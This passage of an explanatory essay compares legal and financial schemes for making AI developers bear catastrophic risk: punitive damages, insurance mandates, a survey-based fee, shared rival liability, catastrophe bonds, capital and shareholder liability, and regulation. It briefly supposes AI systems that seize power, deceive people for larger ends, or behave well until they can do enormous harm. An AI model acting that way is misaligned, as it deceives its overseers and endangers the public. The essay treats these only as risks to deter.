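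An award of $100 billion would bankrupt the developer in the example, which could pay only $50 billion. Its expected cost would still rise from $5 million a year to about $500 million, a large improvement, but its incentives to take particular precautions would be badly distorted. Halving the risk of catastrophe would halve the award to $50 billion, which would still take everything the developer had, so the precaution would save it only about $2.5 million a year. Halving the chance of a near miss would save it about $250 million a year, even if the risk of catastrophe stayed the same.

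A developer rich enough to pay the awards would have much better incentives. Halving its risk of catastrophe would save it $500 million a year. If it halved only the chance of a near miss, the award for each near miss would double to $200 billion, so the developer would save almost nothing.

Weil would therefore combine punitive damages with a law requiring developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. To deploy a model, a developer that couldn't find an affordable policy would need enough extra capital from its investors to insure itself. In the example, private insurers could cover at most a fifth of the $100 billion, so investors would have to provide much of the money.

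### Warnings, juries and courts

Punitive damages can't deter a catastrophe that developers expect to come without warning. Weil accepts this, but told the AXRP podcast that near misses seem likely, for example from a system that cares only about finishing one drug trial or one that tries to seize power before it can succeed. Weil added that the threat of a lawsuit could deter developers even if no incident ever happened. The worrying exception is a system that behaves well until it can do enormous harm, because a developer who expects any dangerous system to behave this way has no reason to fear liability for near misses.

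Developers could also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, a system trained never to deceive patients might still deceive people for larger ends. The formula then raises the award for each remaining accident, but this stops working once the developer can't pay or has eliminated the small accidents.

A jury would also have to estimate the risk of something that never happened. Weil would have the jury ask what a reasonable developer should have believed about the risk before deployment, with help from expert witnesses and tests of the model. Adding up the dangers those tests measure would give a minimum estimate, since there might be others. Weil argues that juries' estimates needn't be precise as long as they don't consistently err in one direction.

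That is true only for a developer that can pay. Suppose juries are equally likely to award $20 billion or $180 billion, an average of $100 billion. The developer with $50 billion would pay either $20 billion or $50 billion, an average of $35 billion. If every jury awarded $100 billion, the developer would pay $50 billion. Random errors therefore weaken deterrence when the larger awards exceed what the developer owns.

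American courts would also have to change the law considerably. They normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and constitutional limits make them reluctant to award a high multiple of the compensation. In the example, the multiple would be 1,000. Weil doubts that courts will make these changes on their own and thinks legislatures are more likely to. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* also suggests paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund, which would reduce the windfall for plaintiffs.

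Trout (2024) objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that developers would learn very little from such awards about which dangers to reduce, and that a strong legal team might be a less risky investment than safety work. This criticism seems strongest for rare incidents, because a developer would have few verdicts to learn from and an enormous amount at stake in each.

*Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024) supports part of Weil's approach. It models products such as self-driving cars, which can cause ordinary accidents and might also cause harm too large for anyone to pay for. In the model, making companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can discourage them from giving AI too much autonomy, and can benefit society even if it reduces research. The right liability rule can also produce efficient research when that research reduces AI's general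 risk.

The result changes if companies can direct research specifically at extreme risk. Chen and Hua conclude in the version published in *The Economic Journal* that liability can't achieve full efficiency in this case, and that regulation limiting extreme risk can do better. A likely reason is that larger penalties for ordinary accidents encourage companies to research how to prevent those accidents, and that research may not prevent a catastrophe.

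### Insurance for catastrophes only

Trout proposes a law requiring only the few leading AI developers to insure, and only against named catastrophes that mainly hurt outsiders. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover, and the insurer could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the law instead made many companies insure every kind of AI harm up to about $100 million, insurers would compete for customers, wait to learn the risks from claims, and exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed.

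Trout would also forbid developers to meet the requirement through a captive insurer that covers only its owner. An overconfident developer could use such a captive to set its own premium based on its optimistic view of the risk. An outside insurer would have its own money at stake and could refuse coverage until the developer took more precautions.

But outside insurers may not want to sell this cover. People in the industry told Trout that a few insurers might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the policy's limit. Trout expects the market to fail above $500 million. Even if insurers agreed to provide $2 billion of cover at the same rates, the premium would be $120 million to $200 million a year.

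Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, which would return any surplus to them. The mutual could borrow engineers from its members to help judge the risks. If developers failed to cooperate, the government could threaten to make insurers form a joint underwriting association, a pool that sells cover the ordinary market doesn't offer. Trout expects such a pool to cost developers more than a mutual and to produce less safety work, though still more safety work than competing insurers would.

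In the example, an insurer that sold a $2 billion policy would have an expected loss from the catastrophe of only $200,000 a year, because it could lose no more than the policy's limit. With $20 billion of cover, the expected loss would still be only $2 million a year.

Trout argues that this may not matter much, because safety efforts probably stop increasing once the possible damage is large enough. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, makes the related argument that protecting a model from theft, testing it in a secure environment and monitoring what it does would prevent both ordinary accidents and catastrophes. The Hugging Face break-in, for instance, exposed the kind of containment failure that could also lead to a much worse disaster.

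This is a good argument for precautions that prevent both common and rare accidents. It is weaker for expensive precautions that are worth taking only to prevent the worst outcomes. Delaying a model for a year might be sensible if it prevented a $10 trillion loss, but an insurer with $2 billion at stake would have little reason to insist on it.

Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks, and would therefore make insurers disclose their assessments of those risks, hold them liable if the assessments are false, and keep some public oversight. The liability might discourage careless assessments, but it could make honest insurers reluctant to give an opinion. *Litigating Catastrophe*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that lawsuits can worsen a catastrophic risk when they target people trying to reduce it, miss its underlying cause and overlap with existing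 regulation.

Even so, insurers have a stronger incentive to be accurate than auditors whom developers choose and pay. Weil compares such auditors to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the companies whose securities they rated. An insurer that is too lenient may have to pay for a resulting accident, up to the limit of its policy.

### A government fee set by an expert survey

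Trout proposes a compulsory government programme for losses that no insurer can cover. Developers of models above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run, and in return the government would cover their liability for those losses. If officials estimated that a disaster would cost $10 trillion and experts put its probability at 0.01%, the fee would be $1 billion. The developer would pay it before anything went wrong, as with a risk-based insurance premium.

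The programme's main difficulty is estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Developers know a lot about their own models but would save money by understating the danger. Trout proposes surveying both developers and independent experts using the Bayesian Truth Serum. The psychologist Drazen Prelec published this method in 2004 as a way to reward honest answers when nobody can check whether they are correct.

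Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. Suppose the question is whether a model has more than a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster. The experts predict on average that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. Because "yes" is more common than predicted, experts who gave that answer score ln(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47, while those who said no score ln(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22. Experts also earn points for predicting the group's answers accurately, and the government pays them according to their total score.

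Experts have a reason to answer honestly because their own opinions affect what they expect others to think. An expert who has seen worrying evidence will suspect that some others have seen it too, and so should expect "yes" to be more common than the group as a whole predicts. That makes "yes" the answer with the best expected score, but only if the expert believes that enough of the others are answering honestly.

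A developer facing a $1 billion fee might accept losing its survey payment if giving poor answers would lower the fee. Trout would pay much more for good answers, or ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. In the second case, the developer could still exaggerate its rivals' risks to raise their fees. Trout would also make sure that most respondents were independent, fine those who colluded and reward whistleblowers.

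Even an honest survey can get the risk wrong if experts share a mistaken belief. If they all estimate a 0.01% risk at 0.001%, the fee would be $100 million instead of $1 billion. Weil's punitive damages have an advantage because a jury would know how a system had failed before estimating the risk. Weil told AXRP that a tax works well for carbon dioxide because every ton does about the same damage, whereas two AI models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

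This is a particular problem for Trout's proposal to base the fee on the computing power used in training. Suppose five similar developers each pay $1 billion and one spends money to halve its risk. If the survey accounted for that developer's precautions, its fee would fall by $500 million. If the survey measured only the average risk of models that size, every developer's fee would fall by $100 million, including those of the four that took no new precautions. The fee would discourage large training runs more reliably than it would encourage precautions.

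Trout would use some of the money to pay for safety research. Developers would contribute to projects they considered useful, and the government would add money according to a formula called quadratic financing. A project's total funding equals the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gave $4 million, the project would receive only $4 million. The formula favours research that several developers want, but they could cheat by secretly paying one another to contribute.

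Fees of $1 billion a year would take 10,000 years to add up to $10 trillion, so taxpayers would have to pay nearly all the compensation. The programme is therefore much better at charging for risk than at saving for a disaster. It could even charge for the risk of human extinction, after which no court or insurer could act, if officials were willing to put a price on it.

### Making rivals pay the rest

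Friedman proposes shared residual liability, under which the developer at fault for a catastrophe would pay all it can and the other leading developers would jointly pay the rest. Friedman models this on state guaranty associations, in which insurers cover the obligations of a member that fails. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from factors such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI.

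Suppose the developer with $50 billion has four rivals that could pay $500 billion each. If it caused the $10 trillion catastrophe, victims could collect $2.05 trillion, compared with $50 billion at present. The developer would still have only $50 billion to lose, but its rivals would have an expected loss of $200 million a year from its activities, or $50 million each, so they would have good reason to check what it was doing.

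AI developers might know better than a government inspector what to look for. Friedman expects them to agree on safety standards, hire outside auditors or form a mutual insurer like those that many large American law firms use. They might also share methods for making AI safer, since a rival's accident would cost them money. This could ease the competitive pressure that Trout thinks matters most. Proposals that charge each developer separately do less to address that pressure.

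However, each rival would gain if somebody else did the monitoring. Suppose a check that costs $40 million would halve the developer's risk of catastrophe. It would save the four rivals $100 million a year in expected losses, but only $25 million each, so none would pay for it alone. Society would gain $500 million. The rivals could share the cost, but reactor owners were slow to start policing themselves, which suggests that the rivals might not organise this until after an accident.

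Friedman suggests exempting safety agreements from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. An exemption would make useful agreements easier, but it might also let large developers set standards that keep small ones out. Rivals would have a legitimate reason to exclude a company that could cost them $2 trillion, so it would be hard to tell caution from an attempt to avoid competition.

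Developers could also reduce their losses by helping one another avoid lawsuits. If a court's finding against one developer would cost all five money, they would all have a reason to keep the evidence from victims. A government that adopted shared liability would therefore need its own access to safety records and incident reports.

The $10 trillion catastrophe would bankrupt the whole group and still leave victims with almost $8 trillion in unpaid losses, making a government rescue of the industry more likely. Friedman also worries that bankruptcy could send a developer's staff and technology to less careful owners. He considers making rivals pay once losses exceed a fixed sum, perhaps as a loan that the company at fault must repay, instead of waiting until that company has lost everything. This could preserve valuable safety work, but it would put less of the company's own money at risk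 from its mistakes.

Shared liability would more easily supplement insurance than replace it. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, explains that commercial insurance would raise the level of damage at which rivals had to contribute. Weil also now supports sharing the largest losses among developers, with a government backstop. In 2024, Weil rejected the Price-Anderson Act as a model for AI because it relieved companies of losses above the cap. These positions are compatible if shared payments add to a developer's own liability instead of replacing it.

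### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could also agree in advance to pay for an AI disaster. Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to raise money to cover losses from hurricanes and earthquakes, and *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes a version for AI developers. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity that would keep it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If a disaster met the bond's definition, the entity would release some or all of the money for compensation. Otherwise, the investors would eventually get it back.

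The money would be available even if the developer went bankrupt, which is the main advantage over a promise to pay later. But the contract would have to define a disaster. Paying only after a court awards damages would be accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI gaining unauthorized control of a certain amount of resources, would be faster, but the event might do little harm or might not occur in a real disaster. Payment could instead depend on total losses across the industry, but a careful developer might then pay for a careless one's accident.

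In their AI Frontiers essay, Reti and Weil estimate that investors in the bonds would want a return of 10% to 14% a year. They assume an expected loss of 2% of the money invested and add four to six times that amount because the risk is uncertain. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million. They think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion.

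Even $5 billion would cover only 0.05% of the $10 trillion loss, so the bonds are better suited to accidents somewhat larger than ordinary insurance covers. A big AI accident would also probably hurt technology shares, so investors could lose money on the bonds and the rest of their portfolios at the same time. Some might want to offset this by betting against technology companies, but others would demand a higher return.

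Bonds would make developers more careful only if careful developers paid less. Reti and Weil would tie part of the yearly payment to an independent index of each company's safety practices. The index would require developers to disclose more information and accept outside audits. Without it, a bond, like a flat insurance premium, could make a rich developer less careful.

Reti and Weil argue that a failure to sell the bonds at a plausible price would suggest the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. It might also mean that investors disliked the contract or didn't trust the trigger. The price would be a poor measure of how bad a catastrophe might be, because investors would lose the same amount whether the damage was $10 billion or $10 trillion. Since nobody would be alive to spend the money after human extinction, investors would have no reason to charge for that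 risk.

*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes similar bonds for unpredictable behaviour by present-day AI systems. Bonds may be more useful for these risks, because investors would have more incidents to learn from and smaller losses to cover.

### More capital, or liable shareholders

A simpler rule would require developers to hold enough money to pay for a large accident. If the developer in the example had to hold $100 billion instead of $50 billion, it could pay twice as much in damages, including the punitive damages in Weil's scheme. Its expected loss from the $10 trillion catastrophe would also double, but only from $5 million to $10 million a year.

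The developer would have to keep the money in safe assets, and couldn't spend it on chips or pledge it as collateral. If the lost opportunities cost the developer 3% of the money a year, holding $100 billion would cost $3 billion a year, three times the expected harm from the catastrophe. The requirement would be cheaper for a giant company with plenty of spare cash, but such a company already has much more to lose. It would affect smaller developers most, and could drive some out of the industry.

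Trout thinks that letting developers satisfy an insurance mandate by holding a minimum amount of assets would waste most of the mandate's potential. Developers would have more to lose but would still rely on their own view of the danger, which might be too optimistic. Capital could still be useful alongside insurance, since a company with its own money at risk has more reason to cooperate with its insurer.

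Lawmakers could also make shareholders personally liable. Under double liability, a rule that once applied to many American banks, the shareholders of the $50 billion developer might owe up to another $50 billion. Their expected loss from the catastrophe would rise from $5 million to $10 million a year, as it would under the capital requirement. Unlike the required capital, the extra $50 billion could stay invested elsewhere until an accident happened.

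Hansmann and Kraakman's proposal goes further and makes each shareholder owe a share of all the unpaid damages. An owner of $1,000 of stock in the $50 billion developer would owe $199,000 after the $10 trillion catastrophe, which many people couldn't pay. If a developer worth $1.5 trillion caused the same catastrophe and paid out its full value, an owner of $1,000 of its stock would owe about $5,700. Unlimited liability could therefore collect far more from the shareholders of a giant company than from those of a small one.

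Founders and employees with most of their wealth in the company would have little else to pay with. Other investors might hold their shares through companies with limited liability, or sell them to people with few assets. Courts would need rules to prevent this, and some way to collect from millions of shareholders in many countries. Evidence from banks suggests that liability works best when it falls on owners who also make the decisions, which is a reason to start with founders and other controlling shareholders.

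### What each proposal would charge for

The table compares the proposals for the developer with $50 billion. The middle column gives the average yearly cost of the catastrophe risk to the developer and anyone else who would have to pay under each proposal. It leaves out costs to taxpayers and uncompensated victims, as well as the profits of insurers and investors.

| Proposal | An accident the developer can pay for | Yearly cost of the $10tn risk | If nobody survives |
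|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Developer pays if liable | $5m | No payment |
| Punitive damages | Developer pays extra after a near miss | about $505m | Payment only if a near miss came first |
| $2bn of insurance | Insurer pays if the policy covers it | $5.2m | Premium wouldn't reflect extinction |
| Government fee | No change | $1bn | Developer has already paid the fee |
| Shared liability, four rivals | No change | $205m | No payment |
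| $500m catastrophe bond | Investors pay if it meets the trigger | $5.05m | No payment |
| $100bn of capital | Developer pays if liable | $10m | No payment |
| Double shareholder liability | No change | $10m | No payment |
| Unlimited shareholder liability | No change | Up to $1bn, depending on shareholders' wealth | No payment |

The effect of these proposals depends on more than the amount of money at stake. An insurer that knew which precautions to require might prevent more accidents with $2 billion at stake than a capital rule that exposed another $50 billion. The fee and the punitive damages would also charge the developer too much or too little if the estimate of the risk were wrong. Still, to cover most of the yearly risk, insurance, bonds and capital would each have to put more than $5 trillion at stake, which is 50 times the capital in the table, 2,500 times the insurance and 10,000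 times the bond.

### When payment cannot deter

A regulator can require a precaution that the developer has no financial reason to take. Suppose the developer could spend $300 million a year to reduce the chance of the catastrophe from 0.01% to 0.001%. This would prevent $900 million of expected harm, but under current law it would reduce the developer's own expected losses by only $4.5 million. A rule could make the developer take the precaution regardless of its assets or its managers' view of the danger.

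A fine has the same weakness as a damages award, so the regulator would need to be able to stop the work before an accident. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) want governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if worrying capabilities appear. They would also let governments restrict what these systems do in important social roles and require security strong enough to keep out state-backed hackers. They support liability too, so they don't see regulation as a complete substitute for it.

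Ramakrishnan (2026) likewise calls regulation before harm occurs "urgently required". Government bodies or independent experts would check that developers were properly investigating and reducing the risks. This would be most valuable for disasters that come without warning, since inspectors could examine a model before it hurts anyone.

Weil's main reply is that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe. A regulator would probably know less than the developers, and might require useless precautions while missing important ones. Liability leaves developers to find the best precautions themselves and rewards them for discovering new ones. Weil also points out that a regulator needs some estimate of the risk to decide how strict to be, so uncertainty is a problem for both regulation and liability.

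This is a strong argument against detailed technical rules, but a weaker one against letting a regulator delay or prohibit a dangerous project, because not knowing how to make a system safe is a reason not to build it yet. A developer with $50 billion to lose could release a dangerous model by mistake, and that could do much more harm than a regulator mistakenly stopping a safe one.

Weil concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that liability has several weaknesses. A developer might move to a country with weaker laws and keep few assets where its victims live. Governments often protect themselves from lawsuits, and their officials respond more to politics than to damages. Safety research also benefits competitors who didn't pay for it, so companies may do too little of it even if they are liable for all the harm they cause. Weil suggests treaties to enforce judgments abroad and public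 funding for safety research. National regulation would also need international agreements to reach foreign developers.

Weil has suggested combining a licence with insurance. The regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and require that much cover, and the developer could release the model if it found an insurer willing to sell it an affordable policy. This could work well for a model that might do $1 billion of damage. For the developer in the example, the worst harm is $10 trillion, which no insurer could cover, so the requirement would amount to a ban. If the regulator accepted less cover, it would have to decide for itself whether the remaining risk was acceptable, a judgment Weil wanted to leave to insurers.
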